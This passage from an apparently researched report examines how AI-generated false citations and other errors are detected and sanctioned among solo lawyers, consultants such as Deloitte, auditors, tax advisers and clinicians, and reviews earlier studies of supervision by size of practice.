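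The judges called the matter "principally about supervision" and thought it didn't matter whether a trainee or ChatGPT had introduced the errors. They referred Rasheed to the SRA. They considered a supervisor who lets a junior's false citation through likely to be more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior develop. The judges were comparing blame, so their view gives clients no reason to feel safer with a lawyer who works alone.

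The other case involved an error by the person in charge. Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser and solicitor, cited a non-existent Court of Appeal case called "Horleston". At first he "unequivocally" denied using AI to draft the document. After searching his browsing history and finding no other explanation, his best guess was that he had clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. When the judges put the same question to Google's AI in slightly different ways, it named different panels of judges for the imaginary case. The tribunal did not refer Mohammed to his two regulators because he had already reported himself to both.

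### A consultant and a director

Even in a tiny firm, dividing responsibility can leave citations unchecked. In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Grimshaw (2026) examines three documents that AML Legal filed for Sabrena Rodney's appeal in a small claim about the return of goods. Mahmood Hussain, a consultant who had qualified as a solicitor in 1995, was running the case. A paralegal helped him prepare the documents using research tools, including the firm's case management software. Hussain reviewed the summaries of authorities but didn't look up the cases, several of which had the wrong citation or were irrelevant.

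Unlike most false citations, these came with warning signs that a careful reader could have spotted without a legal database. One document contained the remark "your client was a litigant in person", which looked like software output addressed to a lawyer. Another cited an evidence bundle but had an empty placeholder for the page number.

Kossar Qureshi, the firm's director, denied drafting, supervising or reviewing the documents. But her name appeared at the end of one of them, the written outline of Rodney's argument, and on the email used to file the appeal papers. She and Hussain blamed a template that inserts the director's name automatically. Judge Grimshaw struggled to accept this explanation because the name was where an author would sign. Qureshi accepted overall responsibility for the firm's systems and supervision. Grimshaw referred both solicitors to the SRA.

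The firm's correction was also incomplete. After the opposing barrister complained about the citations, another barrister wrote a replacement outline for Rodney that acknowledged the earlier inaccuracies. But the other two documents stayed in the papers for the hearing.

### Three lawyers with no apparent supervisor

Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner in New York, represented a company called Affable Avenue in a trademark dispute. Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes his June 2025 brief as "peppered with false citations". According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he then included more in his response to the judge's order about sanctions and in a new brief. A co-defendant's lawyer reported another false citation in August, and Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025) quotes Feldman's apology for a "clerical error". He later argued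 that only 14 of the 60 cases he cited were invented.

In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) quotes her conclusion that Feldman "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". She also made him responsible for the plaintiffs' legal fees.

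The other two lawyers may have had colleagues, but nobody seems to have stepped in for either of them. In *Gregoire v. San Francisco Bay Area Rapid Transit District* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Jessica Barsotti missed a deadline to oppose a motion that could have ended her client's case. Her late response cited four cases, three of which Judge Thomas Hixson could not find. He gave her a week to explain, but she never replied. Hixson fined her $1,000, ordered an hour of training, and had copies of his order sent to her client and the State Bar.

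Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how the city of Cleveland told a federal court that four cases in a brief by Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases, and later offered three others with similar names. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly. In October 2025 the court ordered her to pay $7,500. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026 for this and for misconduct in other matters.

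The table shows how the errors in all seven cases came to light and what happened to the clients.

| Case | Who found the error | Time after filing | What happened to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Judge | 9 days | Represented himself within weeks, for reasons the orders do not give |
| Mattox | Opponents, then the judge | 39 days after the first faulty filing | Lost 11 filings, with 60 days to replace them or face dismissal of the claims |
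| Munir | Judge | 55 days | Judge refused permission for the claim; no stated link to the false citations |
| Rodney | Opposing barrister | More than three months | Won part of the appeal |
| Affable Avenue | Judge; a co-defendant's lawyer for a later error | By mid-August for the June brief | Lost by default |
| Gregoire | Judge | 3 days | Had a defence against dismissal that rested largely on invented cases |
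| Wilson's client | Opponents | About two weeks | Avoided contempt; the case returned to state court |

In Hill, Munir and Gregoire, a judge did the checking that a colleague might have done. This check can happen quickly, but only if the judge has time to look up the cited cases. No one in a similar position reads a solo practitioner's private letter of advice.

Affable Avenue suffered the clearest loss, which resulted more from Feldman's repeated errors and evasive answers than from the original brief. A colleague might have missed the first false citation too, but would have had an obvious reason to check the next filing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company could presumably sue Feldman for malpractice. The value of such a claim depends on whether the lawyer or an insurer can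 pay. A couple Wilson had represented in a roofing dispute won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, which she still owed, along with other debts, when the court suspended her.

### Remedies after a false citation

Most court orders in these cases come too late for the filing that prompted them, but they may protect the lawyer's later clients. The order closest to creating supervision came from a federal judge in Maine. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May the judge told Kelly Guagenty to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a recurrence and to take a course on AI. Such an order could help if the procedures assign a particular person to look up every cited case, though in a solo practice that person would normally be the lawyer who wrote the filing.

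Training is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Webb's firm had trained its staff before the false citation. The risk is now so well known that few lawyers can be unaware of it, although a course might teach them how to check properly. Other owners respond by dismissing whoever wrote the document. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania describes how a lawyer, Anderson, whose firm had filed false citations for IBSpot.com, admitted "wrongful reliance" and dismissed the firm's junior lawyer. Dismissing a junior does not by itself make the owner check the next one's work.

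NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon fined a lead lawyer $15,500 under a formula based on false citations and quotations, and also awarded the defendants their legal fees. Such a formula at least makes the penalty predictable and increases it with the amount of unchecked work, but it is less useful against someone who doesn't pay. Wilson had agreed to pay the $7,500 she owed at $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

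Notifying the client takes little effort and is probably underrated. A solo practitioner has no partner who might tell the client about a false citation, so the client may hear nothing unless the court requires it. Barsotti had seven days to send the order to Gregoire, who could then look for another lawyer while the case continued. But the notice goes through the lawyer who made the mistake, and Wilson failed to send one of the copies that the court in her case had ordered.

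Suspension protects future clients most because it stops the lawyer from practising. But Wilson was suspended more than a year after the $7,500 penalty, and other clients could have hired her in the meantime.

The judges in *Hill*, *Mattox* and *Gregoire* did not require an independent lawyer to check future filings. A court could order such checks for a limited period, at the lawyer's expense, much as audit rules require an outside reviewer for some sole practitioners. These checks would be a closer substitute for a supervisor than another course on AI would be.

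### Certificates before filing

Certification rules are meant to prevent harm. Ropes & Gray's tracker of court rules and decisions on AI has 190 entries that require disclosure of AI use, verification of the content, or both.

A disclosure rule depends on the signer knowing that AI was used. Mohammed and the supervisors at Pinsent Masons could each honestly have signed a statement that they had not used it. A certificate that every authority exists does not depend on that knowledge.

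Lawyers also ignore court rules on AI use. Robertson's court already required a disclosure and certification when Howie filed 11 documents without either. Cervantes failed to make the disclosure required by Kang's standing order on AI. In another Oklahoma case, from July 2025, a lawyer ignored a judge's rules on both disclosure and verification. Ropes & Gray reports that the judge gave only a warning about the false citations. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) describes a Texas judge who penalised a lawyer for failing to disclose AI use even though the case was not about fake citations.

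Certificates may still be useful despite these failures, since their successes leave no public record. The 11 filings in *Mattox* suggest an easy improvement. A missing certificate is visible on the day of filing, so court staff could reject the document before a judge or an opponent spends time on it.

The Upper Tribunal has added the certificate to its claim form for judicial review, the procedure Munir used. A lawyer must now confirm that each authority exists, can be found from the citation given, and supports the point made. Anyone who signs falsely should ordinarily expect referral to their regulator. Both of the tribunal's cases predate the change. The judges had noticed a considerable rise in false authorities in the second half of 2025, so comparing the number before and after the change would be a fair test of the new form, but no such figures seem to be public.

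*Rodney* is a partial test of signatures in general. Hussain signed a statement of truth on one of the faulty documents, but it covered only the facts. The tribunal's wording would also have covered the wrong citations and the irrelevant cases.

Florida adopted a narrower version for all its state courts. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and the rule change published with it, anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Unlike the tribunal's form, the rule does not expressly require that the authorities support the argument. It took effect on 15 June 2026 and also applies to people without lawyers, including a customer who files a platform's draft. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

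The Florida court also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, because these had come to differ from one court to another. That seems sensible for solo practitioners, who have no staff to track each court's rules.

In November 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed the output for accuracy. In June 2024 it declined to adopt the proposal and reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings.

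The court's view has some merit, because Rule 11 already makes signers vouch for their filings, and Howie and Barsotti signed anyway. A specific statement that every cited case exists is still worth having as a reminder, because it is harder to sign out of habit than Rule 11's general certification and takes an honest lawyer almost no effort. However, it leaves a solo practitioner to confirm their own work.

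### Repeat offending

Some lawyers file false citations again after a court catches them, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. The New York State Bar Association compares Feldman with the lawyer in another New York case, *LeTennier*, who also continued after a warning.

Five lawyers accounted for 12 of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's count. If each of the other 102 cases involved a different lawyer, about 5% of the 107 lawyers appeared more than once. This rough estimate could understate reoffending, because most of the cases dated from 2025 and the lawyers had only had months to be caught again. It could also overstate reoffending, because a lawyer may have filed several bad briefs before the first court reacted. This may well have happened with one lawyer who had four cases in 30 days.

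A better study would follow each sanctioned lawyer's filings for a year or two after the sanction, including those that no opponent challenged. It could compare lawyers who only paid a fine with those who had to change their procedures. Until someone does this, judges choosing between training, fines and new procedures are largely guessing which prevents further false citations.

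## Errors, inspections and claims in accounting and medicine

Most of the false citations described so far came to light because lawyers filed them in court, where opponents had a reason to check them and judges wrote about the result. Accountants and doctors rarely have an opponent reading their work. An auditor's working papers stay in the firm's files, and investors see only a short report that looks much the same whether the audit was careful or careless. Tax returns and patient notes are confidential. Tax authorities examine a small share of returns, and many patients never read their notes.

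People who find an error often deal with it privately. An accountant can amend the return, a hospital committee can discuss a missed diagnosis in a closed meeting, and an insurer can settle a claim under a confidentiality agreement. None of these produces a published decision like those Charlotin collects. The public evidence therefore consists of a few cases that became public in unusual ways and inspectors' reports, which mostly describe firms' systems.

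### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to examine the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of penalties for welfare recipients who miss their obligations. This was consulting, not an audit, so audit inspectors would not ordinarily have looked at the work. The 237-page report appeared in July 2025. Newsday (2025) gives the fee as A$440,000, about US$290,000.

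The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had already published Deloitte's report when Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media. The department's *Documents released under FOI* include a journalist's query of 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The query listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. It had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about software design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

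The department wrote that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". The released letters contain no account of who checked the references before delivery, so it is unclear what review the report had passed. The department had agreed to the use of certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte said it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Formatting citations is usually one of the last jobs on a report, so a partner could have read a sound draft before the false references went in. If so, the review failed much as it did at Butler Snow, where the errors were introduced after the original drafter had finished.

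Deloitte was slow to tell its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, that it had used AI. According to Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, Deloitte staff apologised at once for poorly transcribed citations but did not attribute them to AI. She learned of the cause from a letter that Deloitte had sent to a different department. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The employment department demanded a full check of every reference and a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the final version.

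Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review, and the firm sent a corrected report on 26 September. The new version changed the references and the summary of the court case but none of the findings or recommendations. Its covering letter mentions a new passage on the approved use of AI for the technical work, but none on the use of AI for citations. Rishniw had asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that the department confirmed the repayment.

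In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, also appeared to contain invented research. Both reports were public, so any academic could read them. A company that buys a similar report for its own use has no outside reader like Rudge to check it, so it may pay in full for a report with false references and never find out.

### What audit inspectors have found

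The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, examined how the six largest audit firms supervise the automated tools they use to assess risks and gather evidence. All six tested tools before releasing them to audit teams, although some had no written policy for doing so. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mainly counted how many teams used each tool, typically to manage software licences.

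The review also found that firms generally did not monitor whether teams used only approved tools, and relied instead on controls such as blocking unauthorised downloads. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the documents that approved it, while the others left this to training and guidance. The six firms were still working out how to test tools that contain AI.

The firms gave these answers in 2024, when they used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids but not to produce audit evidence, so the review cannot show how often a language model misled an auditor. It does show that the largest firms might not have known, because a firm that counts users but not errors cannot tell whether its second readers catch the software's errors.

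According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write up the results. Inspectors saw only limited use of it in the audits they examined during the year, and the FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor it. The FRC had already issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. Barbour (2026) notes in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the guidance was not a response to deficiencies identified by inspectors. Inspectors may have found none so far partly because the audits they examined made so little use of generative AI.

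The FRC is narrowing its inspections of the smaller firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers as it shifts its focus to the areas of greatest risk. But half of the audits it inspected outside the six largest firms needed more than limited improvements, a higher share than at the largest firms.

Most small British audit practices answer to a professional body instead. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) oversees about 1,800 audit firms. Its *Audit Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) covers 375 visits and 667 audits in 2025. Of those audits, 73% were good or acceptable and 6% needed significant improvement, down from 10% a year earlier. The report contains no finding about AI. The technology that had caused the most trouble since the pandemic was ordinary audit software, which some firms adopted too quickly after years of working on paper. Their staff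 either worked outside the software, so documents never reached the file, or ticked a box without recording what they had done.

In one of ICAEW's examples, an auditor recalculated the value of a manufacturer's stock, but a spreadsheet formula used average hours worked instead of wages. A quality review found the mistake because the formula was in the audit file. A language model's faulty summary of a contract would be harder to spot, because the summary could read well and the inspector would have to open the contract to see the problem.

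The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspected more than 200 firms in 2025 and examined parts of over 880 audits, according to board member George Botic's speech *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. The PCAOB does not seem to have published any inspection findings about AI output. Going Concern describes an earlier PCAOB survey on generative AI that went mostly to larger firms, so it offers little information about sole practitioners. Another board member, Christina Ho, said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind on technology (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025).

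The PCAOB's general inspection results improved sharply in the meantime. Thomson Reuters reports that inspectors found insufficient evidence behind the auditor's opinion in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024. The figures for the next two firms were 34% at BDO USA and 33% at Grant Thornton. These results are weak evidence about AI. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the rates do not describe all of a firm's work, and EY's figure does not reflect the generative AI tools it introduced in 2026.

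Botic worries about the people who will review AI's work. Junior auditors have traditionally learned to judge evidence by doing the basic procedures themselves. If AI takes over those procedures, new auditors may start out reviewing work they have never done. Botic was speaking for himself and offered no data, but if he is right, a large firm could formally keep every layer of review while its reviewers became steadily less able to spot mistakes.

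### Discipline over AI output

The clearest ruling against accountants came from a tax tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal, in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). HMRC, the British tax authority, had charged Elden about £189,000 in capital gains tax on a London flat, along with some income tax. His accountants, Strauss Phillips & Co, a firm of chartered accountants regulated by ICAEW, missed so many deadlines in his appeal that HMRC asked the tribunal to throw it out.

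The accountants wrote Elden's argument against that request. *AI at the tax tribunal*, by the Scottish accountants' professional body ICAS, reports that the argument included summaries of five cases, which HMRC said were inaccurate and came from AI. According to Ross Martin, a tax information service, the firm neither confirmed nor denied using AI until it had seen a draft of the judgment, then admitted it but blamed the errors on human editing "under acute time pressure". The judge held that failing to verify the output was professional incompetence. Elden had relied entirely on his accountants and could keep his appeal if he met two further requirements. Tax Journal also lists a later dispute between the firm and HMRC over costs and unverified AI summaries.

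HMRC had caught these errors by the hearing in September 2025 because the accountants were doing a lawyer's job against an opponent with the staff to read the cases. If the accountants had sent Elden the same summaries in a private letter, he would probably have believed them. Whether anyone notices an AI error seems to depend more on who receives the work than on the writer's profession.

Professional discipline has been much rarer. Tax Adviser's *Disciplinary reports* (2026) describe a student member of a British tax body who used generative AI in an online exam in November 2024, and the magazine reports another student's case from the same exam. Neither case involved a client. No regulator seems to have published a disciplinary decision against a small accounting practice or a tax preparer over AI output in a client's work. Such cases could exist without being public, since penalties against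 American tax preparers are generally confidential unless they go to court.

In its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026*, the FRC expects to give AI "extensive scrutiny" in the year ahead and warns that people under investigation must be able to identify, explain and justify how they used it. The recurring failures in its concluded cases are older ones, such as too little scepticism and evidence.

Investigators' ability to trace an error to AI will depend on the records firms keep. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) notes that some audit firms do not routinely retain the chat messages their teams send during an audit, and that the FRC wants retention policies to cover the use of AI as well. Mullen could reconstruct the Pinsent Masons letter because the firm still had its exchanges with the program. Without such records, an investigator may be unable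 to connect a wrong figure in a signed audit with an AI model.

### Hospitals, independent practice and telehealth

A medical error can hurt somebody within hours, but people may not identify its cause. Doctors now use AI to draft notes from recordings of consultations, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Once the doctor signs a note, a false statement in it looks like the doctor's own. A patient who later complains may not know that software wrote the statement, in which case the complaint will be about the doctor.

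Hospitals have the most people who could notice a wrong dose or a note that doesn't match the patient, and anyone who does can file an incident report. But state laws generally keep the discussions of hospital review committees out of lawsuits, and a 2005 federal law protects many of the reports that hospitals share with outside safety organisations. This confidentiality encourages staff to report mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how many involve AI.

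In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records at several hospitals in the state. The state had accused the company of exaggerating the software's accuracy. Because the dispute was about advertising, the settlement does not show how often the summaries were wrong or whether any patient was harmed.

In independent practice, the patient may be the one to find the error. In 2025 a London man who did not have diabetes was invited to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool at his general practice had produced a summary that listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and named a hospital in a place called "Health City". According to the practice, a member of staff had noticed the mistake but became distracted and saved the uncorrected version to his record. A hospital could make the same mistake, though the next clinician there might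 have questioned the diagnosis sooner.

Telehealth companies are less likely to hear about their mistakes. A patient may speak to one of their doctors once, get worse, and go to a local clinic or an emergency department, where the staff may never contact the company. American medical boards act largely on complaints, so a board may not hear about the mistake either. A company could learn of more errors than a busy solo doctor does if it chose to follow up with every patient. The AI prescribing pilots discussed later are unusual partly because regulators can make error reporting a condition of permission.

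If a person takes advice straight from a chatbot, no clinician is responsible for it, so a medical board has no one to discipline. In a medical journal in 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and was found to have bromide poisoning. His doctors could not see the original conversation, so they could not confirm what ChatGPT had told him. The case became public only because they chose to publish it.

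Malpractice claims are a slow and incomplete source of evidence about any of these settings. Patients in many states have two or three years to sue, sometimes counted from the day they discover the injury, so a claim over a note that AI drafted in mid-2025 could still be undecided, or not yet filed, at the end of 2026. Most claims that lead to payment settle before trial. The national database that hospitals consult records payments made on behalf of doctors, but the public cannot look up a doctor in it.

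### How long errors take to surface

The table shows who is likely to notice an error in each kind of work. Unless otherwise stated, the times are examples, not averages for AI errors.

| Work | Who is likely to notice | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Opposing lawyer or judge | Three days to more than three months in the small-firm cases above |
| Published consulting report | An outside expert | Seven weeks for Deloitte's Australian report |
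| Audit | An inspector or a later auditor | FRC cases of all kinds that settled in 2025/26 lasted 50 months on average |
| Tax return | The tax authority | HMRC issued Elden's notice for 2013/14 in February 2021 |
| Hospital care | A nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor | Hours if a colleague questions it; years if it leads to a claim |
| Independent or telehealth practice | The patient or the next doctor | Until the patient returns, complains or becomes ill |
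| Chatbot advice without a clinician | The patient or an emergency department | Three months in the bromide case |

Clyde & Co attribute much of the 50-month average for audit investigations to a few very large ones, including the one into the collapsed construction company Carillion, and the FRC has had faster procedures since July 2026. At the old average, though, an investigation that began that month would settle in about September 2030. The FRC resolves less serious cases by agreeing improvements with the firm, and these took 17 months on average.

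Audit cases also start differently from court cases. The FRC opened 44 matters for initial assessment in the year to March 2026. According to the text of its enforcement review, the largest source of these was the FRC's own teams, mostly inspectors, who referred 16. A chart in the web version lists the 16 under "horizon scanning" instead, possibly because an AI tool converted the page from the original PDF without any human verification.

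These delays are one reason a shortage of cases is weak evidence that AI errors are rare. Charlotin's database has only a handful of entries for American lawyers from 2023 but hundreds from 2026, so anyone judging by the early count would have badly underestimated how many cases would follow. Courts also detect errors much faster than audit regulators do.

A low detection rate matters as much as delay. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of the 667 audits ICAEW reviewed contained a serious AI error, and that reviewers had a one in ten chance of noticing each error and tracing it to AI. They would still have a 51% chance of finding none. If they could detect and trace half of the errors, that chance would fall to about 3.5%, and the lack of any reported by ICAEW would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1%. Nobody has published a detection rate that would show which assumption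 is closer to the truth.

A lack of reported errors is even weaker evidence of accurate work when tax preparers work alone, because no inspector routinely samples their returns. An invented deduction may come to light only if the tax authority happens to examine that return, and by then the preparer may have repeated it for other clients.

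## Studies of supervised and unsupervised practice before generative AI

Researchers compared solo practitioners with firms, and supervised clinicians with unsupervised ones, long before generative AI. Solo and small practices usually do worse. But they also tend to have different clients, and their practitioners differ in age or training, so very few of these studies isolate the effect of a second reader.

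### Self-assessment in New South Wales

In 2001 the Australian state of New South Wales let law practices become ordinary companies, whose shareholders did not have to be lawyers. In return, each incorporated practice had to appoint a lawyer as director to ensure that it had "appropriate management systems". The law did not define these systems, so the regulator and the profession agreed on ten areas for them to cover, including negligence, delay, billing, conflicts of interest and supervision of staff. Each director rated the practice in every area on a form sent by the regulator. A practice that fell short got advice and time to improve, and the regulator could audit it.

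Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010), in *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, tested whether self-assessment by incorporated law practices reduced complaints. Fortney and Gordon (2012), in *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive*, report that the complaint rate across 620 practices fell by two-thirds after the first self-assessment, to a third of the rate at practices that had not incorporated. Practices that their directors rated highly did not have noticeably fewer complaints than those with low ratings. The researchers attributed the fall to what directors learned and changed while filling in the form. However, an earlier study of 200 practices, by Miller and Ward, linked higher ratings to fewer complaints.

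The main objection is that complaints do not measure errors. Clients complain about what they can see, such as a large bill or an unreturned call. The ten areas came from a list of common grounds for complaint, so a director could learn to keep clients content without improving the legal work. The researchers accepted that complaints are a poor guide to whether lawyers meet their duties to the court, and a false citation breaches one of those duties.

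The study also had no comparison group of similar practices, because every incorporated practice had to assess itself. The researchers did check whether incorporation itself could explain the fall, and concluded that it could not. Two of the three researchers worked for the regulator that ran the scheme, including its head, Steve Mark.

Fortney later surveyed directors of incorporated practices with at least two solicitors. Of the 141 who replied, 71% said their practice had revised its systems or policies because of the first self-assessment, and 47% said it had adopted new ones. These answers suggest that practices did more than fill in the form, though only 40% of the directors responded and they were describing their own diligence.

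According to *Evaluating the Next Generation of Law Firm*, most incorporated practices in Australia are sole practitioners or tiny firms, with few colleagues to read a draft. The scheme was therefore not mainly a test of review by a second reader. If complaints really fell, much of the drop probably came from better routines. That is encouraging for solo practitioners, who can adopt a routine without hiring anyone.

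Illinois has a similar scheme. Since 2018, lawyers in private practice without malpractice insurance have had to complete a four-hour self-assessment course every two years. The *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the Illinois ARDC, the state's lawyer regulator, states that 6,961 lawyers had to take the latest course, of whom 71% completed it and 14% bought insurance instead. Insured lawyers are exempt, so comparing complaints about insured and uninsured lawyers before and after 2018 would be a reasonable replication of the Australian study, but nobody seems to have published one. A Wyoming column, *Office of Bar Counsel* (2018), reports "similar drops" in other places that adopted such schemes, but published studies supporting this are hard to find.

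Evidence from the neighbouring state of Victoria points the other way. Sklar, Taouk and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings*, followed 20,090 lawyers from 2005 to 2015. Those in incorporated practices had 37% higher odds of a complaint than those in traditional firms, after adjusting for size of practice. One possible explanation is that company directors risk less of their own money than partners do. Victoria, too, required incorporated practices to have appropriate management systems. The two studies used different methods, but the Victorian result makes it hard to believe that a legal duty to have such systems reliably cuts complaints.

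### Complaints and discipline by size of practice

Solo practitioners made up 60% of the lawyers sanctioned in Illinois in both 2024 and 2025, and small practices elsewhere also receive more than their share of complaints. The table uses figures from Sklar and colleagues, the Illinois ARDC, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice (2012) and Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration & Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025). As in the counts of AI incidents, a ratio above 1 means a group has more than its share.

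| Group | Share of lawyers | Share of complaints or sanctions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, solo practitioners, 2024 | 24.8% of private practice | 60% of sanctioned lawyers | 2.4 |
| New Zealand, barristers practising alone | 13% | 18% of complaints | 1.4 |
| New Zealand, a second group in practice on their own account | 10% | 30% of complaints | 3.0 |
| Victoria, practices of 1–10 lawyers | 48% | 72% of complaints | 1.5 |
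| Victoria, practices of more than 100 | About 25% | 6% of complaints | 0.2 |

The New Zealand figures suggest that working alone is only part of the explanation. Barristers there drew less than half as many complaints per head as the second group. At the time, they usually received their work through another lawyer, so they dealt less directly with the public.

In Victoria, lawyers in small practices were about six times as likely to attract complaints as those in large ones. After Sklar and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, sex, location and authority over clients' money, the odds were 3.4 times as high. They had no data on each lawyer's field or working hours. Small practices do more family law and wills, where clients are often upset and pay out of their own pockets, so a fuller adjustment might shrink the gap further.

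Age probably matters in Illinois too. In 2025, 58% of the state's solo practitioners were 60 or older, compared with 15% of lawyers in firms of more than 100, so the ratio of 2.4 partly compares older lawyers with younger ones. Most of the lawyers sanctioned in 2024 were over 60. Older lawyers may have let some skills lapse, or may have more responsibility and more clients who could complain.

Some researchers also argue that regulators pursue solo practitioners more readily. Schneyer explains in *On Further Reflection* that American lawyer discipline took shape when most lawyers worked alone, and that it starts only when somebody complains. A complaint about a solo practitioner immediately identifies the person responsible, whereas the fault in a large firm may be spread across several people or lie in the firm's procedures. Arnold and Hagan studied prosecutions in a Canadian province from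 1979 to 1986 and found the highest rates among solo and inexperienced lawyers. Regulators may have watched those groups more closely.

California's legislature required the State Bar, under *Section 6095.1* of the Business and Professions Code, to report whether it brought proceedings disproportionately against solo practitioners and firms of ten or fewer. According to the Daily Journal's *State Bar Issues Discipline Report* (2001), solo practitioners and small firms accounted for nearly 95% of the lawyers investigated and more than 97% of those prosecuted. The share of other lawyers fell from over 5% to under 3%, so once under investigation, a lawyer from a small practice was at least 1.7 times as likely to be prosecuted as a lawyer from a larger one.

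The same pattern is stronger in Victoria. Lawyers in small practices had 3.4 times the odds of a complaint but 13.4 times the odds of a misconduct finding, although the second estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 8 to 23. The regulator started only 2% of complaints, so close surveillance of small practices cannot explain much of the gap in complaints. Bias by the regulator could explain part of the gap in misconduct findings, since they depend on what it does with a complaint. More serious misconduct in small practices could also explain part of that gap, as could large firms' ability to settle with unhappy clients and pay for a good defence. These figures cannot separate the three explanations.

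### Audit firms with more to lose

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) makes a well-known argument for expecting better work from large audit firms, one that doesn't depend on second readers. It defines audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounts and report it. An auditor who already knows a client's business can earn more from that client than a newcomer could, and the client can threaten to take that income away unless the auditor keeps quiet about a breach. But if the silence becomes public, the auditor may lose other clients too, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose by keeping quiet.

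Suppose, using invented numbers, that each client is worth $100,000 to its auditor, and that if the auditor stays silent about a problem in one client's accounts, there is a 10% chance that this will come out and drive away all its other clients. An auditor with five clients would gain by staying silent, because it would keep $100,000 at an expected loss of $40,000. With 200 clients, the expected loss would be $1.99 million, far more than the $100,000 it would keep.

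DeAngelo's argument is mainly about whether auditors honestly report the errors they find. An auditor who has not noticed that a language model misread a contract has no error to conceal, however many clients the firm could lose. A large firm might still spend more on finding errors to protect a valuable reputation, but DeAngelo's reasoning does not imply that it will. The argument also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients to lose when it approved Enron's accounts, but Enron was the main client of the partner in charge of the audit.

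Studies of actual audits face a selection problem, because the largest firms also audit the largest and steadiest companies. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) matched Big Four clients with similar clients of smaller firms. The Big Four's advantage disappeared on all three of their measures, including how far managers seemed to have adjusted reported profits. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) repeated this kind of matching with many different technical choices. Most of those choices showed better audits at the largest firms on most of the study's four measures. The advantage may well be real, but it is small or uncertain enough to depend on how researchers match the clients. The measures are also indirect, since nobody outside the firm sees most audit errors.

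Francis and Yu (2009) compared 285 American offices of the Big Four firms, using 6,568 company-years of audits. Larger offices were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and their clients reported profits less aggressively. Offices of the same firm share its name, manuals and central policies, so these alone do not make their work uniform. Francis and Yu attributed the difference to experience within the larger offices, where an auditor can presumably ask a colleague who has seen the problem before. The study controlled for other differences, but larger offices may still have had clients that were easier to audit well.

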